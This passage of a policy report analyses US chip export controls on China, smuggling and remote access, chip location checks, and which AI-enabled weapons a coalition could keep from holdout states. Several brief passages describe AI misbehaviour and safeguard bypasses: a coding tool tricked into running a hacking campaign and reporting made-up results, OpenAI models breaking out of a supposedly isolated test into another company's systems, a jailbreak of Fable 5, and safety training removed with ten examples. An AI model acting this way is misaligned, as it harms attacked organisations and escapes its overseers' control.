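The approvals still show what policy allowed. If Nvidia and AMD had shipped all 879,000 chips, China would have had enough for more than a thousand data centres of the size at which the November rule starts to require a licence. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, received approval for 272,000 of the chips, or 31%.

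Nvidia still sells China less advanced chips that need no licence. These sales came to $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### Diverted chips

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged the co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and two other people connected with the company over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, much of it servers containing Nvidia chips. If the full $2.5 billion were such servers, at roughly $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, the case would involve 60,000 to 70,000 chips. The charges have not yet been tested in court. In a smaller case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling, as part of a network that American officials said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia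 chips.

Court cases give only a lower limit on smuggling, because they cover only people who were caught. The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis now says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Including its share of the server and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, so that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Washington approved about as many, but most of those were not delivered. The claim deserves caution because it rests on one firm's data and the total is more than ten times the largest court case.

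Nvidia's statements have moved towards the higher estimates. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that in testimony in December 2026 he acknowledged having seen reports of smuggling and said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. His assurance had depended partly on sampling data centres. An expert quoted by CBS said such checks could be honest and still miss a customer who was good at hiding.

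### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by sending its data to a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia, training a model there and downloading the result. No controlled goods enter China. Until November 2026 this was generally legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Bureau had advised that a company selling computing power was not exporting anything, since it sent the customer no goods, software or technology.

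The Trump administration widened the gap by dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 without a replacement. For the next 18 months firms in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* links this to the rapid growth of data centres there that served Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. At a quarter of the total, remote access would add a third to the capacity China has at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell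 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Even if he is right, they could have rented some of the chips lawfully.

The November rule covers chips and servers as well as the rental itself. An exporter must check who a foreign data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns them. If the operator will not disclose this, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator who later starts renting capacity above the threshold to a Chinese company must get a licence for chips it already owns.

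This control has two weak points. WilmerHale doubts whether the 2018 export law gives the Bureau authority over a service that one foreign company sells to another, and notes that the Bureau had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. The threshold also applies to each data centre, or to several linked ones, so smaller rentals remain lawful. These are more useful for answering users' questions than for training, which needs many chips working closely together. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run finished models abroad. SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. If that figure is close to correct, the rule has begun to work before its first deadline.

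Host countries have also responded. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting, and most host governments want American chips more than they want Chinese customers.

### Chips made in China

The ban on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines has held, and ASML has exported none to China since 2019. Yet Fedasiuk and Torres write that by July 2026 Huawei was close to producing millions of advanced AI chips. Chinese factories make these chips with the previous generation of ASML machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and which ASML is still allowed to sell to most Chinese buyers.

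Deep ultraviolet light prints coarser lines than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so factories that use it print one layer of a chip in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes time and can spoil the chip. If a chip has 20 critical layers and each pass succeeds 99% of the time, 82% of chips work with one pass per layer. With four passes per layer, 80 passes must succeed, and 45% of chips work. Real factories have different numbers, but the extra passes are why a country without EUV machines can make advanced chips, though fewer of them and at a higher cost. A government that treats the chips as a strategic necessity may not mind the cost much.

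Memory may limit Chinese chipmaking more than printing does. Huawei relied for years on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, much of it bought before the December 2024 ban, and Chinese memory makers are still learning to produce it in quantity. Huawei said in 2025 that its Ascend 950 chip would use memory of its own. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. That would be the first strong test of whether Chinese chips can support a leading model from start to finish. Most other large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, for training, and would have to rewrite a great deal of code to move to Huawei's chips.

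### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performed about a third as many operations per second as Nvidia's Blackwell, and Nvidia is now selling a newer generation, Vera Rubin. Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Many observers thought Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap further.

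A Chinese laboratory can be far short of chips and still trail its American rivals by only months, so the small gap in models is not the proof of failure that critics of the controls take it to be. Suppose American laboratories each year use four times as much computing power for training as the year before, and better methods, which soon spread to everyone, make each unit three times as effective. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. A Chinese laboratory that always has a quarter as much reaches each level of performance *ln 4 / ln 12* years, or just under seven months, after its American rivals. With a sixteenth as much, it would be only about 13 months behind.

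Published research and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also shorten the delay. Both help a Chinese company match last year's American model. They help much less with serving hundreds of millions of users, which takes computing power in proportion to the number of users. So the controls may limit how widely China can use AI more than they limit the scores of its best model.

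The claim that the controls keep China behind requires evidence that China would have had far more computing power without them. The best evidence is that Chinese companies requested 3.4 million chips in six months and received almost none. Those requests may overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they need. But requests on that scale make it hard to argue that Chinese firms no longer want American chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, also quotes Chinese analysts who accept that tighter controls could partly limit access to computing power. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper with a strong incentive to play this down.

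Huang argues the opposite. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea. On this view, the controls protected Huawei's home market and gave up American leverage, since a country that runs its AI on Nvidia's chips would be hurt by losing them. Tao's analysts likewise expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips. The critics' argument depends on China otherwise continuing to buy American chips, which is doubtful. Beijing set up its main state fund for chips in 2014, and before the October 2022 rule the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was already making chips with circuits of a kind its rivals print with EUV machines.

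Controls can raise China's own chip production and still leave it with fewer chips overall. Suppose that without controls China would buy 4 million foreign chips a year and make 500,000 comparable ones. With controls it gets 1 million foreign chips by all routes and makes 1.5 million. Its own production has grown, as the critics warned, but it gets 2.5 million chips a year instead of 4.5 million. The controls would leave China with more computing power than open trade only if its factories made over 3.5 million a year. Nobody outside China knows its output well enough to say how far it is from the real threshold. Fedasiuk and Torres think that the bans have worked and that the United States is losing ground anyway, because the equipment still on sale lets China catch up.

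The cost to the sellers is also uncertain. Nvidia lost billions of dollars in Chinese sales, but for most of this period it could not make enough chips to meet demand, so other customers probably bought many of the chips that China did not get. Equipment makers cannot replace Chinese customers as easily, because few companies build chip factories. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

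### Can the coalition keep to its own rules?

Each allied government has its own reasons to hesitate over controls. The Netherlands stopped EUV sales to China in 2019 after American pressure, but did not restrict the best of the older machines until September 2023, 11 months after the American rules. Japan's controls began in July 2023. Chinese factories stocked up during the delay and the looser period that followed, and China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales in several quarters of 2023 and 2024. American equipment makers complained that they had lost sales to Dutch and Japanese firms, much as strict members of the older supplier clubs had lost sales to lenient ones.

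Washington has often chosen to negotiate with the allies whose machines it cannot replace. The December 2024 rule exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but covered equipment from South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea is also in an awkward position because Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and need American permission to keep equipping them. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would set a period for talks with allies and then direct the administration to impose the controls on the allies' companies. An earlier version would have stopped ASML from servicing machines it had already sold in China. Eastland reports that the current version lets ASML ask for permission to do so.

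The November rule has burdened some countries outside the core group, including two American partners that the policy does not target, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the Emirates among the places that now need licences, except for companies Washington has approved in advance. Israeli chip designers cannot get one form of approval that is open to designers in Taiwan and most Western countries, so those without another approval face immediate disruption.

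The United States itself has arguably been the least reliable member. It required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, backed down in July, then agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed sales of the much stronger H200. By then it had also suspended a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries, after China restricted rare earth exports. This record may make it harder for the Dutch government to explain to ASML why it must give up a Chinese customer when Nvidia can sell to China for a fee.

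The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Bureau. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies were divided over this rule as well. The rule appeared just after reports of an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, which led Huang to resign for 11 days.

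Congress has since tried to make reversal harder by writing controls into law, because a president can trade away a statutory ban less easily than a rule written by one of his own agencies. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Republicans and Democrats both pressed for stricter enforcement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chairman, Tim Scott, called it a rare point of bipartisan agreement, and that day he approved adding three bills to the annual defence act. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and write restrictions on remote access into law, which could settle WilmerHale's doubt about the Bureau's authority.

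### Finding out where a chip is

Enforcement depends on knowing whether a chip that went to Malaysia is still there. Inspectors can visit, but the Bureau has few staff for the number of chips it must track. The administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough. Inspectors can also be deceived, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

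The cheaper method is to measure delay. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, which proves which chip is replying. The server times the answer. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond) and has to go there and back, so the chip can be at most

*distance (km) = 100 × delay (milliseconds)*

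from the server. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. An operator can slow a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip can therefore look farther away than it is, never nearer. A slow reply proves little on its own, since a busy network would also cause one.

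Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, and as less intrusive than visits or video tours. They recommend using it for continuous checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. It cannot track chips in a warehouse or in transit, because they have not been switched on. It also does not reveal who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia can pass every location test while training a model for a company in Beijing. Rented capacity therefore needs a different check, such as an audit of what cloud companies sell and to whom, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as only moderately effective.

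The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some means of tracking exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to indicate which country its chips were in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could carry out the measures. Nvidia did not reply to requests for comment on Foster's account.

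On 30 November 2026, days before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the total, but it makes it hard to argue that tracking might be impossible.

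By 4 December the Chip Security Act had won approval from the last negotiator it needed, but it was not yet law. It was due to become part of the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As Eastland describes it, the bill directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepts inventory records, a company might comply without its chips ever answering a signal, and records are easier to falsify than the time a signal takes to travel.

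## Which AI-enabled weapons could a coalition keep from holdouts?

Controls on chips make it harder to train the largest AI models, but a hacker, a drone maker or a biologist can use AI with very few chips. A coalition that wanted to keep AI-enabled weapons from holdouts would therefore need a separate chokepoint for each kind of weapon, and some kinds may not have one.

| Threat | Scarce input | Who controls it | How fast an outsider can replace it | What one holdout or private group could do |
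|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Made-to-order DNA and laboratory skill | A few dozen DNA companies; nobody controls the skill | At once for a state with good laboratories, perhaps years for a private group | Start an epidemic that spreads worldwide |
| AI-run cyberattack | The most capable models | A few American companies | Months, using models that anyone can download | Shut down hospitals, banks or power supplies for a time |
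| Autonomous weapons | Cheap motors, batteries and electronics | Mostly Chinese manufacturers | Quickly, because the parts are ordinary goods | Kill in proportion to the number of weapons |
| Very capable military AI | Tens of thousands of AI chips | The United States and its allies, and increasingly China | Years for the chips, hours to copy a finished model | Unknown, possibly all of the above |

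### Biological weapons

To make a virus from scratch, a group needs DNA that carries the virus's genetic sequence and people who can turn that DNA into live virus. Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots will supply skills that used to take years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of that concern. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work alone through tasks that resemble making a virus, using a harmless one. Half, chosen at random, could use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

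Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive (69% succeeded, against 55%), and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that participants most needed to see the work done by hand.

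The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn amateurs into virologists in 2025. But only nine people finished the core sequence, too few for the trial to detect a modest effect, and AI companies have released much stronger models since. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill and might gain more from good advice.

Well-funded groups have failed at biological weapons before because they lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet Union, by contrast, secretly built a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A government that can run a programme of that size doesn't need a chatbot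 or a DNA supplier to make such weapons.

Made-to-order DNA is probably the best chokepoint for keeping biological weapons from private groups. Companies that sell it can screen orders by comparing each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2009, says that its members, who have promised to screen, account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But a buyer needs only one seller that does not screen.

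Screening also fails at companies that practise it. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI design tools can now rewrite a toxin so that it no longer resembles anything on the screening list but may still work. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that many such designs passed the screening software then in use. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

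Governments have been slow to make screening of DNA orders compulsory. A 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. The European Commission proposed making screening a legal requirement in December 2025. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, though these mostly produce short pieces.

A coalition could close much of the commercial gap in DNA screening by requiring its drug makers and universities to buy only from suppliers that screen. DNA companies earn most of their money from such customers in rich countries, so the rule would put pressure on suppliers everywhere. It would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade ban more than an arms embargo, because screening would cost a DNA company much less than losing those customers. But it would do nothing about a holdout government that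 makes its own DNA.

### AI-run cyberattack

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the hackers tricked the company's coding tool by presenting the attack as a test of defences, then left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it. The tool attacked about 30 organisations and got into a few. Its output included made-up results, so the hackers had to check its work.

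The scarce input for these weapons is a sufficiently capable AI model. A few American companies make the best models and can refuse to serve a customer. They cannot control who uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. How long restrictions on closed models can work therefore depends on how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

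The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured part of that lag in July 2026. They tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break through. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. On a harder test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so in about half the cases.

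In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a realistic simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations were comparable, Kimi K3 reached in July roughly the level that the best closed models had reached at the start of the year, so it lagged by about half a year. The lag looks longer for writing new attack code. The closed models also ran without their usual safeguards in the July test, so their scores overstate how much they would have helped an ordinary attacker.

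Estimates of the general lag are similar. Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months in October 2025, and the AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months that December. Epoch's estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones is longer, at seven months, probably because some of the strongest open-weight models in earlier years were American.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and others can remove the model's built-in safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. They also did this to a closed model, through the customisation service its maker sold.

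One hostile group can do serious but usually reversible damage with cyberattacks. Ransomware has closed hospitals and a fuel pipeline, and an attack in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. In July 2025 a Google system found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its maintainers fixed it before hackers could exploit it. Most break-ins so far have relied on old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, so basic maintenance would stop many of them. Badly funded hospitals and town councils are the least likely to do that maintenance, and a state without access to the best models would be similarly vulnerable.

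A six-month lag helps if defenders use it well. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain class of flaw, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. If software makers use the closed model to find and fix four fifths of those flaws in the meantime, attackers who download the open model will find only the remaining fifth. But if organisations take a year to install the fixes, the lag helps them little.

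Denying models to holdouts also cannot prevent accidents inside the coalition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in an environment OpenAI believed was isolated.

### What happened when Washington closed the model chokepoint?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. The order applied to all countries and to foreigners employed by Anthropic in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to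 Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the order for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter against the Amazon technique. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

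The department had used letters of this kind before, but Just Security, an American law and policy journal, called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and the order contradicted its earlier advice that remote access was not an export. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

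Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

The order probably didn't keep anything dangerous from a holdout. Anthropic reran the Amazon test on eight other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them reproduced the demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but others can check the claim about Kimi because its weights are public. An order could matter more for abilities that only the best models have. According to Anthropic, an earlier Mythos preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser without help. A licence rule might deny a hostile state several months of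 use of abilities like that.

The order was also poorly designed as leverage. In the joining condition *A + B + pS > V*, lost access (*A*) gives a state a reason to join only if members keep that access. The June order cut off France and Canada along with Russia and China, and no ally could have kept access by accepting a rule. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The exemption of 26 June was closer to conditional access, but it favoured American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

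The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the ban may push other countries towards Chinese models, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. An 18-day interruption is weak evidence of a lasting shift, but older cases make one plausible. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny others GPS. Washington also restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely stopped by 2000, because programmers could publish and copy the software anywhere. The analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading either.

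### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that armies already use such weapons and that the weapons are spreading fast. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* is more cautious, reporting that drones that choose their own targets have struck in a few conflicts but that armies have not deployed them widely.

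A coalition could withhold almost nothing that a holdout needs to build small AI-enabled attack drones. Such a drone consists of motors, a battery, a camera and a radio, and it can cost a few hundred dollars. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of them. To recognise a target, the drone also needs software that anyone can copy and a cheap processor of the kind hobbyists put in robots. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia board of this type in a Russian drone. Chinese companies make most of the parts, so China has the most control over supply, and it has required export licences for some of them since 2023. A Western coalition without China would have less control over drones than Western states have had over Russia's supply of microchips.

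A coalition can limit the harm from one holdout more easily with drones than with germs, because drones do not reproduce. Ten drones can kill dozens of people and a million can destroy an army or a city, so disarming each state or group removes roughly its share of the danger. Radio jamming, nets and interceptor drones also reduce losses, although jamming works less well against drones that need no radio link to a pilot.

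Governments have not yet agreed on any binding rule about autonomous weapons that a coalition could enforce. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against it. The following month, North Korea boasted of a torpedo system that uses AI.

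In November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers and decides by consensus, met for a week in Geneva. An expert group had unanimously adopted its report on autonomous weapons in September, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to begin negotiating rules, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries favoured legally binding rules and that some formal meetings had to be cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure.

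The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while campaigners called the result a delay.

States that want a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the objectors, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five members that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they would leave. An autonomous weapons ban would face the same difficulty, because the states that most want these weapons either have them already or border a state that does.

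### Very capable military AI

A state that wants to train its own leading model for military use faces the tightest chokepoint of the four, because it needs 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips working together. In Gomes's summary of Epoch AI data, the United States has about three quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China has about 15%. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value of chipmaking equipment. North Korea and Iran could not train such a model with the chips they can make or smuggle today, and even Russia would struggle.

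Nobody knows how much harm such a system could do. It might help its owner design pathogens, break into networks and direct drones all at once. It could also do AI research, and so help build a more dangerous system. A nuclear power could still retaliate unless the system found a way to locate that country's submarines or disable its command network, and neither has happened.

The advantage that chips give the coalition may be temporary. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to restrain it. Barnett considers a possible regime in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and limit research that would weaken these rules. He lists 15 developments that could defeat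 the regime and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

His first premise is that governments can track most powerful chips now but may not be able to later. A few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it draws well over 100 megawatts. But if SemiAnalysis is right that 750,000 to a million restricted chips have reached China, there are already more unrecorded chips there than a leading training run needs. The Chinese government could probably find them, so for China the premise depends more on Beijing's consent than on the number of chips.

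Barnett also expects the computing needed for a given ability to keep falling. The estimates he cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find a cluster of 100 chips, training must become a thousand times more efficient before a hidden cluster could train the model. That would take a little over six years at the slow rate and about 20 months at the fast one. Much of this progress comes from experiments on large clusters, so a regime that restricted those clusters would probably slow it.

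The premise that nobody can verify the deletion of a trained model is stronger. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive, and developers make many copies during training. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but stealing a copy of a model leaves the original intact. A few chips are enough to run the copy. This is a good reason to control training, since controlling the use of a finished model would mean monitoring very small clusters everywhere.

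How soon the window closes also depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model qualifies. But if a model that can find critical flaws in every major operating system already does, the window has partly closed. Defences can also make an old copy of a model less dangerous. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful as companies fix them, though this may not be true of a model that helps to design germs.

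The most important premise for a coalition is that restraint must be global. Barnett allows that pressure or the threat of force might contain a few states that refuse, as long as they do not hold many untracked chips. Nuclear history only partly supports this. Pressure did not stop North Korea, but that country had its own uranium and has no comparable source of advanced chips. Denial should therefore work better against a small holdout in AI than it did in the nuclear case, at least until training needs far fewer chips. China is too large a producer to treat this way. Barnett's regime would begin with an agreement between the United States and China, and each would then bring in its allies.

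He recommends acting early because nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance. That advice is sound if early measures have few downsides, as he says. Gomes doubts that they are harmless, arguing that restricting access without offering a monitored alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips and unaudited providers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that users will get around any single point of control, so governments should combine several.

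These positions are closer than they look, because Barnett wants small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips, and renting would give them the kind of monitored access that Gomes asks for. Foreign buyers will accept this arrangement only if they believe their access will last, and the June order gave them a reason to doubt that.

### How much does it help to cut the number of holdouts?

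The value of a partial regime depends on how likely each remaining holdout is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are *n* holdouts, and each has the same independent chance *r* of causing one in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

*1 − (1 − r)^(nT)*

Over 30 years this gives:

| Yearly risk per holdout | 20 holdouts | 2 holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 45% |
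| 0.1% | 45% | 6% |

If each holdout has a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, a regime that wins over 18 of 20 holdouts still leaves the chance of catastrophe close to even. If the risk is 0.1%, the same success makes a catastrophe unlikely. Two holdouts at 1% are as dangerous as twenty at 0.1%, so making each holdout ten times safer reduces the risk as much as winning over nine tenths of them.

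The formula probably overstates how much a coalition reduces the risk, because the states that give in first tend to be the least dangerous (the selection effect again). Suppose 18 of the 20 holdouts each pose a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other two each pose 2%. Winning over the 18 cautious states would lower the 30-year risk from 83% to 70%. The regime would look nine tenths complete by a count of members, although most of the danger would remain.

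The risks are also not independent. If someone publishes a dangerous model, every holdout gets it at once. For the same average risk, this dependence makes it less likely that any disaster happens, but more likely that several happen together.

Deterrence lowers *r*, and nuclear history gives some idea of how far. The nine nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for a combined 500 years or so, and none has used one in war since August 1945. If each state had a 1% chance of doing so every year, the chance that none would have done so is under 1%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be about 60%. The yearly risk per state has therefore probably been well below 1%, though there have been some narrow escapes, and luck may explain part of the record.

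That experience applies best to weapons whose source is obvious. A missile can be traced to its source, and a large drone attack usually can be too. A government might hope to release a germ or launch a cyberattack without anyone proving it was responsible. Deterrence also does not prevent accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Anthrax rarely passes between people, but a leak of a contagious germ could have spread far beyond the city.

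Defences reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. If vaccines, air filters and early detection stopped nine out of ten attempted epidemics, a yearly risk of 1% per holdout would fall to 0.1%, and the 30-year risk from two holdouts would fall from 45% to 6%. Defences don't require anyone's consent, and they also protect against attackers the coalition has never identified. Defences against cyberattack already exist and mostly need money and effort. They are much weaker against a new pathogen, because developing and producing a vaccine takes months while the disease spreads.

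Private groups inside member states add a risk that pressure on holdouts can't remove. If these groups together have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk from them over 30 years is 14%. Adding two holdouts, each with a 0.1% yearly chance, raises the total to 19%. In that case, the coalition would gain more from screening DNA orders at home than from winning over its last two holdouts.

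## How would proposed AI coalitions deal with states that refuse to join?

Researchers have written several plans for a coalition that would limit dangerous AI and pressure states outside it. No government has adopted any of these plans, so the evidence on how they would work comes from their terms and from similar older regimes.

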